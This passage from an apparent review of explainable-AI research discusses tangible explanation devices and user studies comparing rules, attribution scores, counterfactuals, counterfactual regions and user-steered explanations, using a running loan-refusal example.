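| How it describes an item | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| What it predicts | 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| How it combines the two descriptions | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Which numbers it multiplies | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| The result of a calculation | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.7 |

All the gains were statistically significant except the first group's gain in calculation. (The paper gives its p-value as 0.739, which doesn't fit the other figures and is probably a mistake for 0.074, but neither value would be significant.) Children could judge the dot as dim, medium or bright, but they couldn't read a number from it. The group with the tablet could see the numbers and did much better on calculation, but these children were also older on average, so the tablet may not account for all of the difference.

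These are large improvements in understanding, and the children reasoned well with the device. One pair thought the knobs multiplied, and confirmed it by setting one knob to 1 and its partner to 0. The result was 0, which ruled out addition because 1 plus 0 is 1.

The light could also mislead children. In the second group, only one child recognised the multiplication straight away, and four took it for subtraction because turning a knob takes light away. In the final test, three children in the first group answered in terms of the device. When asked what a recommender system predicts, one wrote that the circle gets brighter when you turn the knobs up.

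Neither study had a control group. Researchers explained each activity and helped the children, who took the same test twice, so an hour with a worksheet and two adults helping might have taught them as much. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler approach could achieve similar results with less effort. The children did learn while using a tangible device, an outcome the TangXAI and TofuML studies did not measure, but we can't say that they learned because the device was tangible.

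The subject matter also differs from that of most explanations in earlier sections. The children learned how a type of system works in general, while a refused applicant wants to know about one decision by one model. Nobody has tested whether a physical object helps explain a single decision.

### Understanding by making things

Tests like these may overlook how understanding develops. In *Matters of Explanation*, Klumbytė and Draude (2025) draw on research that treats thinking as something people do with their bodies and surroundings as well as their brains. On this view, understanding develops while people handle things, try them out and talk about them, so the process matters as much as the finished explanation. They object to the usual picture, in which a system has a certain amount of explainability and passes some amount of understanding on to the user.

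The main example is a cardboard pinball machine that explains the temperature setting of a large language model. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the temperature determines how strongly the choice favors the most likely words. To apply a temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the model is completing "a house of" and considers only three words.

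| Word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wood | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| glass | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| paper | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

A low temperature makes the model predictable, and a high one gives unlikely words more of a chance.

In the pinball machine, three felt balls stand for three words. The player lifts a gate, the balls roll down a board, and the first one to reach a funnel at the bottom completes the sentence. The middle ball starts directly above the funnel, so without pins it usually arrives first. Adding wooden pins represents raising the temperature, because the balls bounce off them and another one may get there first.

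Klumbytė and Draude built the machine with three other people at a workshop they had helped organise. They write that building it made them start to see language models as a kind of "probability machine". The group learned a good deal from repeated arguments about whether the machine represented temperature accurately, and whether it needed to. When the felt balls rolled badly, someone suggested weighting them, but that would have complicated the probabilities.

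Anyone who has built a model of something will find this plausible. But the evidence is the impressions of two people who already believed in the approach, and they describe their examples as illustrations, not full case studies. Also, if the understanding came from making the machine, someone who only plays with the finished one may get much less of it. That would be a problem for a lender, which could give applicants a finished object but could hardly have every applicant build one.

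The machine isn't very accurate either. If the board is symmetrical, the two outer balls have the same chance of winning, but at a temperature of 1, "glass" is three times as likely as "paper". A player would correctly learn that more pins mean more surprises, but might wrongly conclude that all the less likely words are equally unlikely.

The art installation *Diffusion TV* (Park, 2026) uses a similar approach for image generators. It is a 1987 television, converted so that rotating the antenna takes the viewer through the stages by which a diffusion model turns noise into a picture. The tuning knob switches between channels with extinct animals, endangered animals and imaginary animals of the future. Park generated all the pictures and sounds in advance and saved the output of each step, so the screen shows the model's actual intermediate images.

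The metaphor is less exact than the pictures. Adjusting a television antenna makes an existing picture clearer, whereas a diffusion model creates the picture as it removes the noise. Visitors might therefore think that the model retrieves stored photos of animals, a common misunderstanding of image generators.

We don't know whether the installation helped visitors understand diffusion models. Park showed it in Seoul in May 2025 and watched how people used it, but didn't run a structured evaluation. Most visitors seemed to find the antenna intuitive, and older people, who remembered televisions with antennas, managed better than some younger ones. Park accepts that the installation doesn't guarantee a precise understanding of diffusion models and plans proper audience studies.

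### Is the object faithful to the model?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model does. An explanation of a refused loan has to be faithful, even if an artwork doesn't. Colley and colleagues deliberately left accuracy out of their framework, reasoning that each application has its own requirements, and focused on the user's overall experience. Their 2023 test couldn't have addressed accuracy anyway, because there was no actual model for the Lego blocks to explain.

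A physical explanation can be unfaithful in two ways. The explanation method may be wrong about the model, which can happen in any medium, and the object may distort what the method found. Suppose the loan scores of 3, 2 and 1 become cubes with sides of 3, 2 and 1 centimetres. Their volumes are 27, 8 and 1 cubic centimetres, so the cube for the missed payment weighs 27 times as much as the cube for savings, though its score is only three times as large. Bars that differ only in length avoid this. Zhou and colleagues cite research that found people misjudge the sizes of spheres more when volume represents the data than when surface area does.

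Objects also go out of date. When a lender retrains its model, it can update a web page within seconds, but existing blocks will still show the old scores.

Briteller avoids most of these problems because the device is itself a recommender that calculates with light. The only inaccuracy comes from the optics and the viewer's eyes. This works only for models simple enough to build physically. Even the lender's formula would be difficult, because missed payments lower the score and Zhou and colleagues note that negative values are hard to represent with light. For a larger model, the device would be a simplified substitute, and someone would have to check how often its outputs match the model's.

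When people enjoy an explanation, its faithfulness to the model matters more. Väänänen and colleagues say that an explanation should help people to trust a system as much as it deserves, which may mean trusting it less. An object that people find cute and satisfying could easily raise their trust whether or not it is accurate. None of these studies tested for this, but a study could easily do so by giving half of the participants blocks of the wrong lengths and checking whether they noticed or trusted the model less.

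### Access, cost and the number of features

The strongest practical case for tangible explanations may be that they could help people who can't see a chart. Väänänen and colleagues suggest tactile interfaces for people with visual impairments, but the idea was one of the themes from the ChatGPT exercise, and they didn't test it. Several of the objects described here would be of limited use to a blind person. Briteller and the sandbox's projected colours depend on sight. *Diffusion TV* would offer a blind visitor only its sounds, which also become clearer as the antenna turns.

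Blocks, notches and textured surfaces would work by touch. For the loan, they would have to improve on speech, because a screen reader can read out "missed payment, minus 3" in a couple of seconds. Touch could help more when the information is a shape, such as the curve of predicted diabetes risk by age, which is tedious to hear as a list of numbers. A blind user could follow a raised version of the curve with a finger and find where it gets steep. A sensible first experiment would compare the raised curve with speech among blind participants.

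Cost is a disadvantage for almost every other use. Physical systems take much more effort to design than ordinary teaching materials, as Zhou and colleagues say, and are expensive to make, change, maintain and distribute. Zhou's team kept Briteller cheap with flashlights and lenses, and used a tablet when better optics and sensors would have cost too much. A museum can spread the expense over thousands of visitors, and a hospital might keep one device for many patients, but a lender that sends thousands of refusals a month is better off with letters.

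The number of features is a harder limit. The Lego blocks covered two and Briteller covers three, and one of the children said Briteller couldn't handle something with many more attributes. Displays with moving parts can show more. Taher, Hardy and colleagues (2015) built a physical bar chart with a 10 × 10 grid of bars that change height, which could display 100 attribution scores. It could also display the lender's score for ten applicants at ten levels of savings, so that users could see and feel how the applicants' curves differ.

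That would cover most credit models, but not the 8,469 genes in the breast-cancer example or the 150,528 numbers in a small photo. A designer could show only the features with the highest scores, as many on-screen explanations do. But Cheon and colleagues found that for credit, such short lists often leave out everything the applicant could change, and a wooden version would leave out the same things. Concepts are a more promising way to shorten the list. A doctor could hold ten objects, one for each concept in the knee X-ray model, such as a bone with a spur, and replace any that the model got wrong.

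## What do people understand from each format when it is tested?

Researchers have tested on-screen explanations far more often than physical ones, usually by paying people online to read an explanation and answer questions about it. The results often seem to conflict, partly because the studies measure different things. For the lender's model, a study could measure:

- Prediction: the participant sees a new applicant and says whether the model would approve them.
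- Knowledge of the model: the participant says which features the model used, or which change would reverse a refusal.
- Decisions: the participant decides whether to grant a loan with the model's advice, and the researchers compare the decision with what the borrower really did.
- Feelings: the participant rates their own understanding, confidence, satisfaction or trust.

Someone can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a model is right about five borrowers out of eight. A person who knows its formula can predict all eight outputs but will still make three bad decisions if they follow its advice. To do better, they have to notice when the model is wrong, and an explanation can make that harder. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that people who saw the importance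 of each feature predicted a model's outputs more accurately but were worse at detecting its mistakes. In a study of college admissions by Cheng and colleagues, explanations raised people's test scores but not their sense of understanding.

### Rules, scores and counterfactuals

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 people examples of a decision tree's behaviour, with explanations that answered "why", "why not", "how to" or "what if" questions, and then tested their understanding. These question types later went into the XAI Question Bank. The "why" explanations worked best, and the "why not" explanations led to lower understanding. For a decision tree, a "why" explanation is a rule taken directly from the model that lists the conditions that produced the output.

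Rules also did well in a more recent experiment. Delaunay and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to judge someone's risk of obesity or of reoffending, using an AI model's prediction. Each participant saw attribution scores, a rule, a counterfactual or no explanation, and each explanation was either text or a graphic. That made 14 groups of 20 people. After each of four cases, participants ticked the features they thought the model had used.

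Delaunay and colleagues scored these answers for precision and recall against the features in the explanation. Precision is the share of ticked features that the explanation listed, and recall is the share of listed features that the participant ticked. If an explanation lists two features and a participant ticks three, including one of the two, their precision is 1/3 and their recall is 1/2.

On the obesity task, rules had a median precision of 0.9. Attribution scores had a median above 0.5 on both tasks. Counterfactuals scored about 0.3, no better than no explanation. Participants given rules also felt they understood the obesity model best.

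People could have understood the counterfactuals and still produced the low precision figure. "With savings of 5,000, we would have approved you" names one feature, but the lender's model uses three. Someone who ticked all three would be right about the model but get a precision of 1/3. Delaunay and colleagues accept that participants couldn't know whether other features played a role, and probably relied on their own ideas about obesity. Most participants did pick out the features that the counterfactual mentioned. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a counterfactual gives people an incomplete idea of which features a model uses, which is less of a problem for someone who only wants to know how to get the loan.

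The choice between text and graphics mainly affected people's confidence. On the obesity task, graphics made people more confident in their final answer, but on the reoffending task they had no clear effect. Text helped people find the listed features in scores and rules, while graphics helped them find the features in counterfactuals. This difference was statistically significant only on the obesity task.

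Other studies have found mixed results on whether pictures help. VanNostrand and colleagues presented the same counterfactuals as tables, sentences or number lines and found no difference in understanding, though people with number lines finished in 6 minutes on average, compared with about 8 for those with sentences. Wang (2026), in *Is explanation the cure?*, a doctoral thesis on recommender systems, found that text alone generally gave clearer understanding, and that irrelevant or poorly matched visuals could cancel the benefit of a fuller explanation. These results are compatible, because the number lines showed the same information as the sentences and added nothing distracting.

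Delaunay and colleagues also found no correlation between how well people thought they understood the model and how well they identified the listed features. Some participants who received no explanation didn't seem to notice, and still commented on how good the explanation was.

### What people read into an explanation

Most tests check whether people take in what an explanation contains. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, also tested whether people realise what it leaves out. Their 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, each saw four explanations of models that predict the risk of a disease:

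- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the whole model
- a plot of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual in words, generated with FACE
- the model itself, as a decision tree or an equation

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so the right answer to the other was always "cannot infer". For the bar chart, one such statement was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The chart showed that the two features mattered, but not whether increasing them would raise or lower the risk.

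Participants correctly judged the statement they could infer 85% of the time with the plot, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. For the statement they couldn't infer, the counterfactual did best, with 39% correct, and each of the other three did significantly worse. Even 39% is only slightly better than the 33% expected from random guessing among the three answers. People who did well on the statements they could infer were no better at recognising the ones they couldn't.

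If the refused applicant were given a counterfactual containing "with savings of 5,000", the typical mistake would be to conclude that savings counted most against them, when the missed payment did. If they were given a chart of the lender's most important features, the mistake would be to assume that it shows what to change, or by how much.

People were also overconfident in some of these mistakes. Those who wrongly drew a conclusion from the bar chart were more confident than those who correctly said they couldn't draw one. The same was true of people shown the model itself, but there was no clear difference for the plot or the counterfactual. So the evidence of overconfidence is strong for feature importance, the format closest to the attribution scores that lenders use.

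The design may exaggerate how much better counterfactuals were at preventing false conclusions. A confused participant who answers "cannot infer" to everything will get every unsettled statement right and every settled one wrong. Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than the bar chart and the plot, so some of their caution may have been confusion. Confusion can't be the whole explanation, because people also found the model itself hard, yet they did worse on the unsettled statements with it than with counterfactuals. Many people also know that a high body mass index goes with diabetes, so some who answered "true" may have been using that knowledge instead of misreading the chart.

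One remedy is to add a second explanation that prevents the likely mistake. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes choosing pairs of explanations this way, provided they are consistent and don't repeat each other. A refusal letter might say that savings of 5,000 would have been enough, and that the missed payment counted most against the applicant. The second statement would correct the false impression about savings, but it would need testing to see whether it also made applicants worry about a payment they can no longer make on time.

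### One point or a whole region?

A counterfactual leaves out much about nearby cases, and VanNostrand and colleagues tested whether adding this information helps. Their 252 participants played loan applicants whom a model had refused. Half saw a single counterfactual point, such as an income of $854, and half saw a region, such as an income between $412 and $1,013. The region gave a range for each of the model's four features and guaranteed approval for any combination of values within those ranges. In the running example, a region might be savings of 5,000 to 8,000, an income of 40,000 to 60,000, and one missed payment.

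Participants answered three types of questions, four of each. They chose which of three changes was most likely to lead to approval, predicted the decision on a new application, and said which feature of an approved application would lead to a refusal if it changed slightly. The confidence score counts how often they chose "very likely" rather than "somewhat likely" in the four predictions.

| Measure | Range | Point | Region |
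|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0–12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding | 0–25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confidence in predictions | 0–4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

The difference was very large and held for all three types of question. People given regions were also much more satisfied and slightly more trusting. If the third type of question offered all four features as answers, guessing would score a little over 4 out of 12, so the people given points had learned very little that they could use.

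A possible reason, judging from the comments, is that 45 of the 125 people given points assumed that an application close to the point would probably succeed. The refused applicant's savings of 4,900 are very close to 5,000 but still lead to a refusal. People given regions only had to check whether each value was in its range.

The test favoured regions, since a region contains the answers to many of the questions and a point doesn't. It therefore shows that people can use the extra information, but not that ranges are inherently easier to understand than single values. The result is still useful because real applicants rarely end up with exactly the figures in their letter. VanNostrand and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bove and colleagues in which several counterfactual points helped people understand better than one did, so a lender that can't compute a reliable region could offer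 several points instead. Ranges also need to be reliable. Participants in the test could trust theirs completely, but RaMiCo's averaged rules changed the model's decision as predicted only about three-quarters of the time.

In this study, people who felt they understood more tended to actually understand more, unlike in Delaunay and colleagues' experiment. This may be partly because the analysis combined both groups. Regions raised scores for both felt and actual understanding, which would produce a correlation even if nobody within either group could judge their own understanding.

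### Do counterfactuals help people predict a model or just please them?

Psychologists had reason to expect counterfactuals to work well. To understand "if you had drunk less, you would have been under the limit", a person has to think about both what happened and what could have happened. A causal explanation, such as "you were over the limit because you drank too much", requires thinking only about what happened. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, predicted that considering more possibilities would help people understand a system's decisions.

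One study tested 127 people with a simple system that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. People who had read counterfactuals predicted the system's decisions more accurately than those who had read plain descriptions, but no more accurately than those who had read causal explanations. Participants still found the counterfactuals more satisfying than the causal explanations and trusted them more.

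Participants also understood explanations about categorical features, which have a few separate values, better than explanations about continuous ones such as weight. VanNostrand and colleagues' result suggests a reason. If a lender recorded only whether an applicant had missed a payment, "with no missed payment, we would have approved you" would let the applicant know the outcome for both possible values. "With savings of 5,000" covers only one of thousands of possible values, so the applicant has to guess whether 4,500 would have been enough. For a yes-or-no feature, a single point therefore gives as much information as a region. A study that uses mostly categorical features will tend to make point counterfactuals look better than a study that uses continuous features such as income and loan amount.

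Prior knowledge also matters, and some researchers remove its influence by inventing a world. In Alien Zoo, a game by Kuhl and colleagues, players choose plants to feed creatures called Shubs and have to work out which plants make them thrive. *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) reports that counterfactuals helped players of this game compared with no explanation, and made the system seem easier to understand. It also reports that Dai and colleagues (2022) found no benefit in either an invented setting or an agricultural one. Their participants performed about the same with counterfactuals, with "prefactual" explanations of what would happen if something changed in future, and with simple descriptions, and rated all three about equally helpful.

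According to VanNostrand and colleagues, another experiment by Kuhl and colleagues found that people learned an abstract game faster from the closest counterfactuals than from more plausible ones. Plausibility couldn't help players recognise or follow the advice, because they had no idea what a Shub, the game's invented creature, typically eats. Loan applicants do know what a typical income is, so plausibility might help them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that small changes help people learn where a boundary lies than that lenders should ignore plausibility.

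### Do explanations lead to better decisions?

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared six kinds of explanation with no explanation in a study of 286 people working with an AI agent. The formats included feature importance, decision trees, similar cases and counterfactuals. It emphasises the benefits of counterfactuals and the shortcomings of showing only the AI's confidence.

Later results are less clear. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, after eight practice cases with feedback. One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four other groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: SHAP scores, a rule, three similar cases, or three counterfactuals from DiCE. The researchers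 compared each decision with the true outcome. The AI was right in five of the eight cases.

Cau and Spano had expected SHAP scores to improve accuracy the most, but no format made a significant difference at the threshold set in advance. Counterfactuals came closest, but the abstract's claim that they "enhanced overall accuracy" is too strong for a result that missed that threshold.

A follow-up analysis gives some idea of where counterfactuals might have helped. If its baseline was the cases in which the AI was wrong, as the wording implies, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 in those cases and made almost no difference when the AI was right. Cau and Spano instead suggest that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct predictions but sometimes lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Those two claims can't both be true, because there were only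 two possible answers, so following a correct prediction meant making a correct decision. Helping people reject wrong predictions would be the more valuable effect, but confirming it would take a new experiment.

Cau and Spano's participants found counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than SHAP scores. Similarly, Chae and colleagues (2025), whom Cau and Spano cite, found that counterfactuals improved performance but left people less satisfied. In contrast, Warren and colleagues found that counterfactuals satisfied people more than causal explanations did but helped them no more. The amount of material may explain some of this difference. Warren and colleagues' participants read short statements about a simple system, while Cau and Spano's had to compare three altered versions of an application with eleven features.

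The content of an explanation mattered as well as its appearance. Similar cases had no measurable effect, even though they looked almost identical to the counterfactuals on the screen. A similar case shows what happened to someone else, and the reader has to work out which differences matter. The differences shown in a counterfactual change the decision, so at least some of them must matter.

Cau and Spano also tested whether the best format depends on a person's need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. They split participants at the median score into groups of 143 and 145. The groups didn't differ in accuracy or in how hard they found the task, and an analysis using the exact scores gave the same result. Both groups said they relied most on the details of the application, then on the explanation, and least on the AI's prediction and confidence.

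Participants' behaviour suggests that the AI's confidence influenced them more than they realised. High confidence more than tripled the odds that they agreed with the AI. A lender's staff might respond the same way. If so, making the confidence figure accurate could improve their decisions more than choosing a better explanation format.

Results also vary with what people already know and whether the AI is right. Cau and Spano describe a study by Wang and Yin in which attribution scores were the most useful format for people who knew something about the subject. In another, by Chen and colleagues, showing people similar cases improved their predictions of income, but only when the AI was right. Experiments will therefore favour formats that encourage agreement if the AI is nearly always right, and formats that encourage doubt if it makes many errors.

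### Does it help to let users steer?

An interactive explanation lets a user say which features may change, and many researchers expect this to improve understanding. Suffian and colleagues tested two such methods in a version of the Shub game, where players chose how many leaves of each plant to feed a creature within a budget. If their choice failed, two of the three groups could ask for a counterfactual diet. One group's suggestions came from DiCE and the other's from UFCE, which looks for the smallest change within ranges that the user sets. The third group got no help.

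UFCE led to better performance, understanding, satisfaction and trust, and players followed its suggestions more than DiCE's. However, the sample was small. The analysis covered 70 of the 101 people recruited: 24 without help, 20 with UFCE and 26 with DiCE. An attention check excluded 8 of the original 36 people in the DiCE group but only 2 of 23 in the UFCE group. If frustration with DiCE made people stop paying attention, comparing the remaining players isn't fair.

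The experiment also can't show that steering helped, because both methods accepted user input. A later paper wrongly describes it as comparing counterfactuals with and without user feedback.

The later paper, *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect of steering much better. It points out that users of an interactive explanation often get more information as well as more control. A loan applicant who tries a savings slider at twenty positions sees twenty results from the model, while an applicant who gets a letter sees only one. If the first applicant understands more, the extra results could be the reason, rather than the control.

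Kölmel and colleagues gave 64 students in technical subjects half an hour to generate as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked. One group could use sliders to make a feature more or less likely to change, or to exclude it. For a second group, the software set the sliders at random, and a third had fixed settings. The six features were labelled A to F so that nobody could guess the answers from general knowledge. One feature was the outcome, three determined it, and two had no effect on it. Participants had to identify the features that mattered, predict the outcome for new cases and say which change would reverse it.

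The three groups did not differ in measured understanding or satisfaction. People with fixed settings felt they understood the most, while people who controlled the sliders reported the most mental effort and frustration. With only about 21 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but it does not support the idea that control alone improves understanding.

Kölmel and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against giving loan applicants control over which features can change. A student has no reason to prefer a change in feature B to a change in feature C, so excluding one of them is only a way to explore the model. An applicant who can't earn more this year has a good reason to exclude income. Doing so may not help them understand the model, but it will give them advice they can follow, a benefit the study wasn't designed to measure.
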